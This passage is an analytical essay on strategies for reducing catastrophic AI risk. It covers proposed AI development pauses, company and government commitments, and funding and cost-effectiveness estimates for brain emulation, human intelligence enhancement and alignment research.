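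The most detailed proposal for a delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified agreement between the two countries that gives researchers a decade to solve alignment. Ordinary AI remains in wide use, and the economy roughly doubles every year.

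A ten-year delay helps some routes much more than others. By 2040, automated alignment researchers could have been working for more than a decade, and the designers of Scientist AI would have had time to train large models. But 2040 is still seven years before the earliest date for help from strong reprogenetics, and close to a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Either route would need a longer delay, closer to the scenario's alternative Plan S, which one person who worked on *AI 2040* describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

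In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked why Plan S left out human enhancement, which he considered the best use of the extra time. He also suggested uploading a few wise people and running them at high speed. One of the writers replied that enhancement was only one way to prepare the world, alongside better public debate and reliable lie detectors. He worried that enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner. The reader said he hoped to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, which the writer thought almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even in 60.

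The writer is probably right about the whole world, but alignment research may not need enhancement on that scale. Producing a thousand greatly enhanced researchers would be a far smaller project than changing the genes of most future children. The researchers would still need about 20 years to grow up, so a 25-year pause could be long enough, but a ten-year pause would be too short.

### What companies and governments have agreed to

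The commitments so far are much smaller. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek international coordination with China on safety. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company he thinks is winning the race.

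Some of this has happened. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, a voluntary White House accord recommends similar steps for other companies, and the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested using it to track the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. These steps could help people notice and discuss dangerous progress, but none requires anyone to stop.

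In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November by outlining a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the limits might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

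If companies had to wait 90 days after each of four successive models, they would lose about a year in total. An extra year could be very useful to automated alignment researchers, but it would make almost no difference to reprogenetics.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says a strong AI law could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since some Republicans also want to act. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so they would need up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Donald Trump opposes binding rules, so Wiblin expects narrower measures first, such as making companies protect their models from theft.

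A 20-year pause would also have to survive several changes of government in more than one country. Anyone who funds a slow route because they expect such a pause relies on political support that does not exist yet. That support could grow quickly, since two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters AI is advancing too fast.

### Could AI build the slow routes faster?

Another plan is to first align an AI capable enough to be useful but not to take over, and then use it to develop emulation or enhancement. A reader of *New cause area* proposed a version in which an aligned superintelligence would develop biotechnology faster and more safely than people could.

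How much AI can help depends on a route's serial time:

total time = serial time + (remaining work ÷ speed-up)

Suppose strong reprogenetics takes five years of laboratory work and then 20 years for the children to grow up and be educated. AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total from 25 years to 20.5. Suppose emulation takes 20 years of work that AI can speed up and 18 months of serial steps that it can't. The same tenfold speedup would cut that total from 21.5 years to 3.5.

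Even excellent AI would not shorten childhood, or the time it takes to grow neurons in a dish or soak brain tissue in the chemicals that preserve and label it. Adult enhancement may have a similar delay, because someone with an improved brain might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, and researchers would have to wait that long to learn whether each treatment worked.

AI could help researchers choose better experiments and run more of them in parallel. With enough laboratories, they could test a thousand treatments on neurons at once, but they would still have to wait for the neurons to mature. In adult enhancement, Benson-Tilsen expects each experiment to depend on the results of the last one, so fewer could run in parallel.

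AI development has fewer delays of this kind. AI that helps a laboratory study neurons can also help developers train better AI, and software experiments give results in hours or days. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model in which superintelligence arrives within about a year once AI can improve its own software without people. As explained earlier, an emulation project would probably need more than a year after AGI, so under this model superintelligence would arrive first unless people held AI at a safe level until the project was finished.

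The plan also needs AI trustworthy enough for the work. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. But many jobs in emulation research need much less trust. For example, an AI without good values or much freedom to act could still do a lot of the neuron tracing, because people can check its work against the images. Working out how neurons learn would require more judgement, and would produce the knowledge that AI developers could most easily misuse.

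If people could trust the AI to run the whole project, they could probably also trust it to do alignment research, and would have much less need for emulated researchers. The plan is most useful with AI that is good at laboratory science but not reliable enough to supervise its own successors. The plan would require people to hold AI's abilities at about that level for several years.

Such a halt would change the order of the two slowest routes. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than reprogenetics if AI doesn't help. But with strong AI and a five-year halt, researchers might finish an emulation before the first children of a reprogenetics programme reached school age.

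## Where would the next dollar or researcher do most good?

The most detailed public estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. AI safety grants would not have to achieve much to beat that. The slower routes are attractive mainly because hardly anyone works on them, so an extra person could make a large difference if the route can work at all.

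### Who works on each route, and who pays

Charitable funding for AI safety is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, gives figures for 13 funders that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many of these figures are best guesses. In an earlier edition, the compiler expected Longview Philanthropy to direct $350 million in 2026, after doubling its growth over the first half of the year. By November the estimate was down to $200 million.

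The 2026 total counts some money twice because it passes through two funders. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also allocates its $1 billion to all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. But the total leaves out government programmes and whatever AI companies spend on aligning their own models.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, though they say the number is hard to estimate. According to their project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), everyone focused specifically on emulation could fit in a single workshop room, so the real number may be well below 500.

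The table marks each figure as measured, announced or guessed. The amounts for reprogenetics and BCIs cover only part of what people spend on them.

| Route | People | Money now | Cost to next decisive milestone | Cost to full use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | About 1,100 in 2025 (guessed) | $570 million in 2025 (partly measured), $1.85 billion in 2026 (announced and guessed) | Agents that write good papers on open questions: about $1,100 in model fees per attempt (measured), number of attempts unknown | Unknown | Foundations, AI companies, governments |
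| Guaranteed safe AI | Unknown | £59 million for ARIA's whole programme (announced) | Critical software with proven security: within that budget (announced) | Unknown | British government |
| Scientist AI | 15 at LawZero's launch (announced) | Up to C$300 million (announced) | Small models trained from scratch: within that sum (guessed) | Billions for a model of leading size (guessed) | Canadian and German governments, donors |
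| Whole brain emulation | Under 500 (guessed) | About $33 million a year (guessed) | A fly-sized brain: $100 million to a few hundred million (guessed) | Tens of billions (guessed) | Mostly academic grants |
| Strong reprogenetics | Unknown | $2–4 million in one charitable round for all kinds of enhancement (announced) | Correct epigenetic marks in human cells: unknown | At most tens of billions for research, then $100,000 a child (guessed) | Investors, parents, a few donors |
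| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | $900 million in two funding rounds (announced) | A test of mental work by people who already have implants: small (guessed) | Far more than $650 million (guessed) | Investors |

Even the lowest estimate for a fly-sized emulation, Schons's $100 million, equals about three years of the field's present funding, but it is only about 5% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Those funders have the money but would have to move it from other work.

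A donation also does more good if no one else would have paid for the work. Investors already put hundreds of millions of dollars into brain implants because they expect to sell medical devices, so another million from a charity would change little. They have less reason to pay for a list of the epigenetic marks that a healthy egg needs, since any competitor could use it once it was public.

### What $100 million of emulation research might buy

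*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the memo by djbinder, assumes that early emulation research pays off in only one situation. AGI arrives, governments halt further development, and people use the AI they already have to build emulations before the halt collapses. The value of a $100 million grant is then

risk removed = 1% × 0.3% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

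The 1% is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, multiplied by a 10% chance that the world can then sustain a moratorium. The 0.3% is how much the grant raises the chance that emulations arrive before the moratorium ends. The 10 percentage points are how much arriving in time would lower the risk. At the same rate, a billion dollars would lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

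The 0.3% comes from an estimate that the grant would make emulations arrive 0.3 months, or about nine days, sooner. djbinder assumes that if AGI is ten years away, other funders will spend $600 million on emulation before then, which would make the grant about 15% of the total. All the research together would save only two months, because AI would redo most of it faster and better after AGI, and the grant's 15% share of that is 0.3 months. The grant would save about a week if AGI is three years away, and three days if it is 20 years away.

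If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, removing 0.003 percentage points of risk would save about 250,000 lives on average, at roughly $4,000 each. That would be good value by the standards of most charities, but AI safety grants could easily do better. If all the grants expected for 2026 reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would remove about 0.05 percentage points per billion dollars, 18 times as much as emulation. The next dollar of grants usually does less good than the average one, but emulation would be the better choice only if that dollar did less than an eighteenth as much.

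### The most that arriving earlier could gain

Even with the ideal moratorium, nine days can't matter much. Suppose a moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in each month and emulations take T months to build. A grant makes them arrive Δ months sooner, where Δ is small. The grant changes the outcome only if the moratorium collapses during the time it saved, and the chance of this is approximately

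gain ≈ Δ × h × e^(−hT)

The last factor is the chance that the moratorium survives for T months, and Δ × h is the chance that it collapses in the short period that matters. A very stable moratorium makes h tiny, so emulations would have arrived in time anyway. A very fragile one makes the last factor tiny, so they would have been too late anyway. To find the value of h in between that gives the largest gain, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

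Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, so h = 1/T

The grant is therefore most useful when the moratorium lasts, on average, exactly as long as the project. Putting h = 1/T back into the formula gives

largest gain = Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

The calculation sets T to 12 months, but djbinder lowers the result to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The formula gives 0.3% for a moratorium that lasts an average of either about four months or about seven years. If the average were 20 years, the gain would be 0.1%.

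Since 1/e is about 0.37, the gain can never exceed 37% of the fraction of the project that the grant saves. Nine days is a fortieth of a year, so the ceiling is about 0.9%. A grant could save more if governments stopped AI development before AGI and people had to build emulations without its help, because early work would still be useful. djbinder leaves this case out. If the project took 20 years and the grant saved one, the largest gain would be 1 / (2.718 × 20), or 1.8%. That is twice the earlier ceiling. It doesn't change the case for emulation much, but it shows that the estimate depends on AI making early research obsolete.

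### How far could the estimate move?

The next table shows the basis points of risk removed per billion dollars for different values of two inputs: the months saved, and the chance that both emulations are useful and a moratorium holds. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| Months saved by $100 million | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | **0.3** | 3 |
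| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, even though none of the inputs is absurd. Someone who considers a moratorium likely and copied researchers essential could reasonably get a result of 10, which would make emulation competitive with a lot of AI safety work. The chance of being in the right situation deserves the most scrutiny, because it is the product of two round guesses and no experiment provides evidence about either.

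The estimate also varies with the size of the grant. djbinder gives 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for a $10 million grant, which might be worth making, and 0.05 for a $1 billion grant, which would not. The smaller grant looks good because he assumes that it saves 0.15 months, half as much as a $100 million grant. If its benefit depended only on its share of the field's spending, as he assumes for the $100 million grant, it would save about 0.04 months and the estimate would fall to about 0.4. The estimate of 1.5 makes sense only if the best few projects are far better than the average one.

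One of the projects listed in *At a glance* at about $10 million is a research organisation to study how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. A clear answer for mammals could be much more valuable than an ordinary data set.

### Could the side effects outweigh the benefit?

The estimate leaves out any harm from speeding up AI. By the memo's own figures, given earlier, the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would add about 0.002 percentage points, about seven times the 0.0003 that the grant removes. On these figures, the grant does net harm if an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, and most people who want to slow AI down would say that it does.

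The 0.8-day figure depends on how much the world spends on neuroscience, and the available figures conflict. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that worldwide funding for basic neuroscience averaged about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, or 1% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. That would be surprisingly little for the whole world. The brain-research company Flourish alone reportedly has that much money.

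In a footnote, djbinder says that the $0.5 billion figure has no citation and that Claude, which helped write the memo, gave $2–4 billion as a more reasonable estimate. Total neuroscience spending is about $30 billion, but most of it goes to disease research. The right number depends on which research could help AI. It may also be changing, since the NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025 than in past years, according to The Transmitter's *Funding and policy*.

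The 0.8-day estimate assumes $1–2 billion of neuroscience research. With $0.5 billion, the grant would be a larger share of the research and would bring AI forward by 2.2 days, so it would do net harm if a year of preparation were worth more than 0.05 percentage points. With $4 billion, it would bring AI forward by 0.3 days, and the threshold would be 0.4 percentage points. Correcting the neuroscience figure upwards therefore helps the case for emulation, but probably not enough.

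### The third person and the three-thousandth

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working to speed up human intelligence amplification. People who enter a field early can usually choose the best projects, leaving the rest to those who come later.

A common way to estimate how much one more person adds to a field is to assume that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The third person in a small field then adds ln(3/2), or 0.41 units of progress, and the 3,000th person in a large one adds ln(3,000/2,999), or 0.00033. If a unit of progress were equally valuable in both fields, joining the smaller one would do about 1,200 times as much good.

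The advantage of joining the smaller field depends heavily on whom one counts. An informal count found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, not 3,000. Few people work on amplification in order to reduce the risk from AI, but many geneticists, fertility doctors and stem-cell biologists do research that reprogenetics needs, and Benson-Tilsen cites their progress as a reason for optimism. If 300 of them count, a number invented for illustration, the advantage falls from 1,200 times to about four. In the earlier example with a 5% yearly chance of AGI, saving a year was worth about ten times as much on a quick route as on a slow one. The smaller field's advantage would make up for that difference if it were 1,200-fold, but not if it were fourfold.

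A field can also be small because people have looked at it and found better things to do. The people who proposed gene editing in adult brains moved on to embryos, and AE Studio dropped its BCI plan and turned to alignment. Their decisions are evidence about the prospects of the routes they left.

Whether neglect is an opportunity for a funder depends on its cause. Benson-Tilsen says amplification is somewhat taboo, which leaves easy work for anyone willing to build the field. American law also bars federal funding for research on human embryos. Neither is evidence that the biology won't work. But Benson-Tilsen also says many people avoid the field because they expect AGI soon, which is a good reason if they are right.

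The logarithm can also mislead because some projects achieve almost nothing until they are nearly complete. A third person can write a useful review of stem-cell methods, but can't build a fly-sized emulation that needs $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the field is so small that each person's presence or absence can shape it. But if *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is right that a half-finished emulation would mainly help AI developers, a talented newcomer could do more harm than good.

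### When is it better to split the money?

Suppose five donors have $100 million each. The first grant to the best route lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, and each further grant to it does half as much as the one before. The first grant to a second, much worse route would lower the risk by only 0.04 points. If all five donors choose the best route, they lower the risk by 0.775 points in total, compared with 0.79 points if the fifth donor chooses the second route instead.

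Benson-Tilsen thinks donors make this mistake in practice. Each gives to the cause they judge most important without checking what others have funded, partly because nobody keeps a complete list. A route can then get almost nothing even though every donor would agree it deserves a little.

A weak route may deserve little funding. In the same example, if the first $100 million for emulation removes only 0.0003 points, as djbinder estimates, the twelfth donor would be the first to fund it.

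Backing one route is better than splitting the money when returns don't fall as funding grows, or when a project needs all the money before it produces anything. It is also usually right for a small donor, whose $10,000 won't noticeably reduce the value of the next grant. She can give all of it to the route that other donors have most underfunded, because what matters is the balance of total funding across donors.

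A second route is worth more if it succeeds when the first one fails. If alignment research has a 60% chance of success and amplification has an independent 5% chance, amplification raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 0.4 × 5%, or 2 percentage points. If alignment research has only a 10% chance, amplification adds 4.5 points. This is one reason people who expect alignment research to fail, like Benson-Tilsen, care so much about other options. However, the two chances are not independent, because both could fail if AGI arrives in 2028.

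Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, recommends emulation research as a hedge of this kind. It argues that if computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, building still larger ones will not be cost-effective, and that progress will then depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the human brain. But in that case emulation research would be especially likely to supply those ideas to AI developers, so the hedge would be most dangerous in the same situation where it is most useful. Carboncopies also expects to know within a few years whether building larger clusters has failed, so a cautious funder could wait until then to decide.

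### How funders have divided their money

Benson-Tilsen's description of donors as uncoordinated is less accurate than it may once have been, because Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the grants expected in 2026 and knows what it is funding. It reports that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and recruiting people into the field. In July 2026 it announced a single $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which is more than Schons's estimate for a fly-sized emulation. A funder of that size could pay for the next emulation milestone.

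The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn started funding in 2019, spreads its money a little more widely. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of its $34 million that year went to AI and 7% to biology-related risks, which left about $2.4 million for everything else. In 2026 SFF recommended $63 million in its main round and set aside another $2–4 million, or 3–6% as much, for a separate round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. It offered about the same for animal welfare and for climate change.

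By 1 November, SFF had not announced who would get the enhancement money. The final amount could be quite different from what SFF expects, since one part of the main round received $31 million when SFF had expected to give it $2–4 million. If this round were the 13 funders' only enhancement money, it would be 0.1–0.2% of their total. Someone who thinks there is even a small chance that amplification is essential could fairly call that too little.

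Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, may change the balance. Its 15 evaluators include Benson-Tilsen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom favour making people smarter. The fund had not published its choices by 1 November either.

Able people who can lead AI safety projects are probably harder to find than the money to fund those projects, and more money doesn't automatically produce more researchers. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, while expected grants more than tripled in a single year. Manifund reports that Coefficient is now looking for founders to start new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

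The best choice for a researcher therefore differs from the best choice for a donor. A machine-learning researcher who switched to brain scanning could no longer use most of her skills and would leave a field that is short of people like her. A stem-cell biologist would have to learn a new subject before she could contribute to alignment, but she could start on the epigenetic problem right away.
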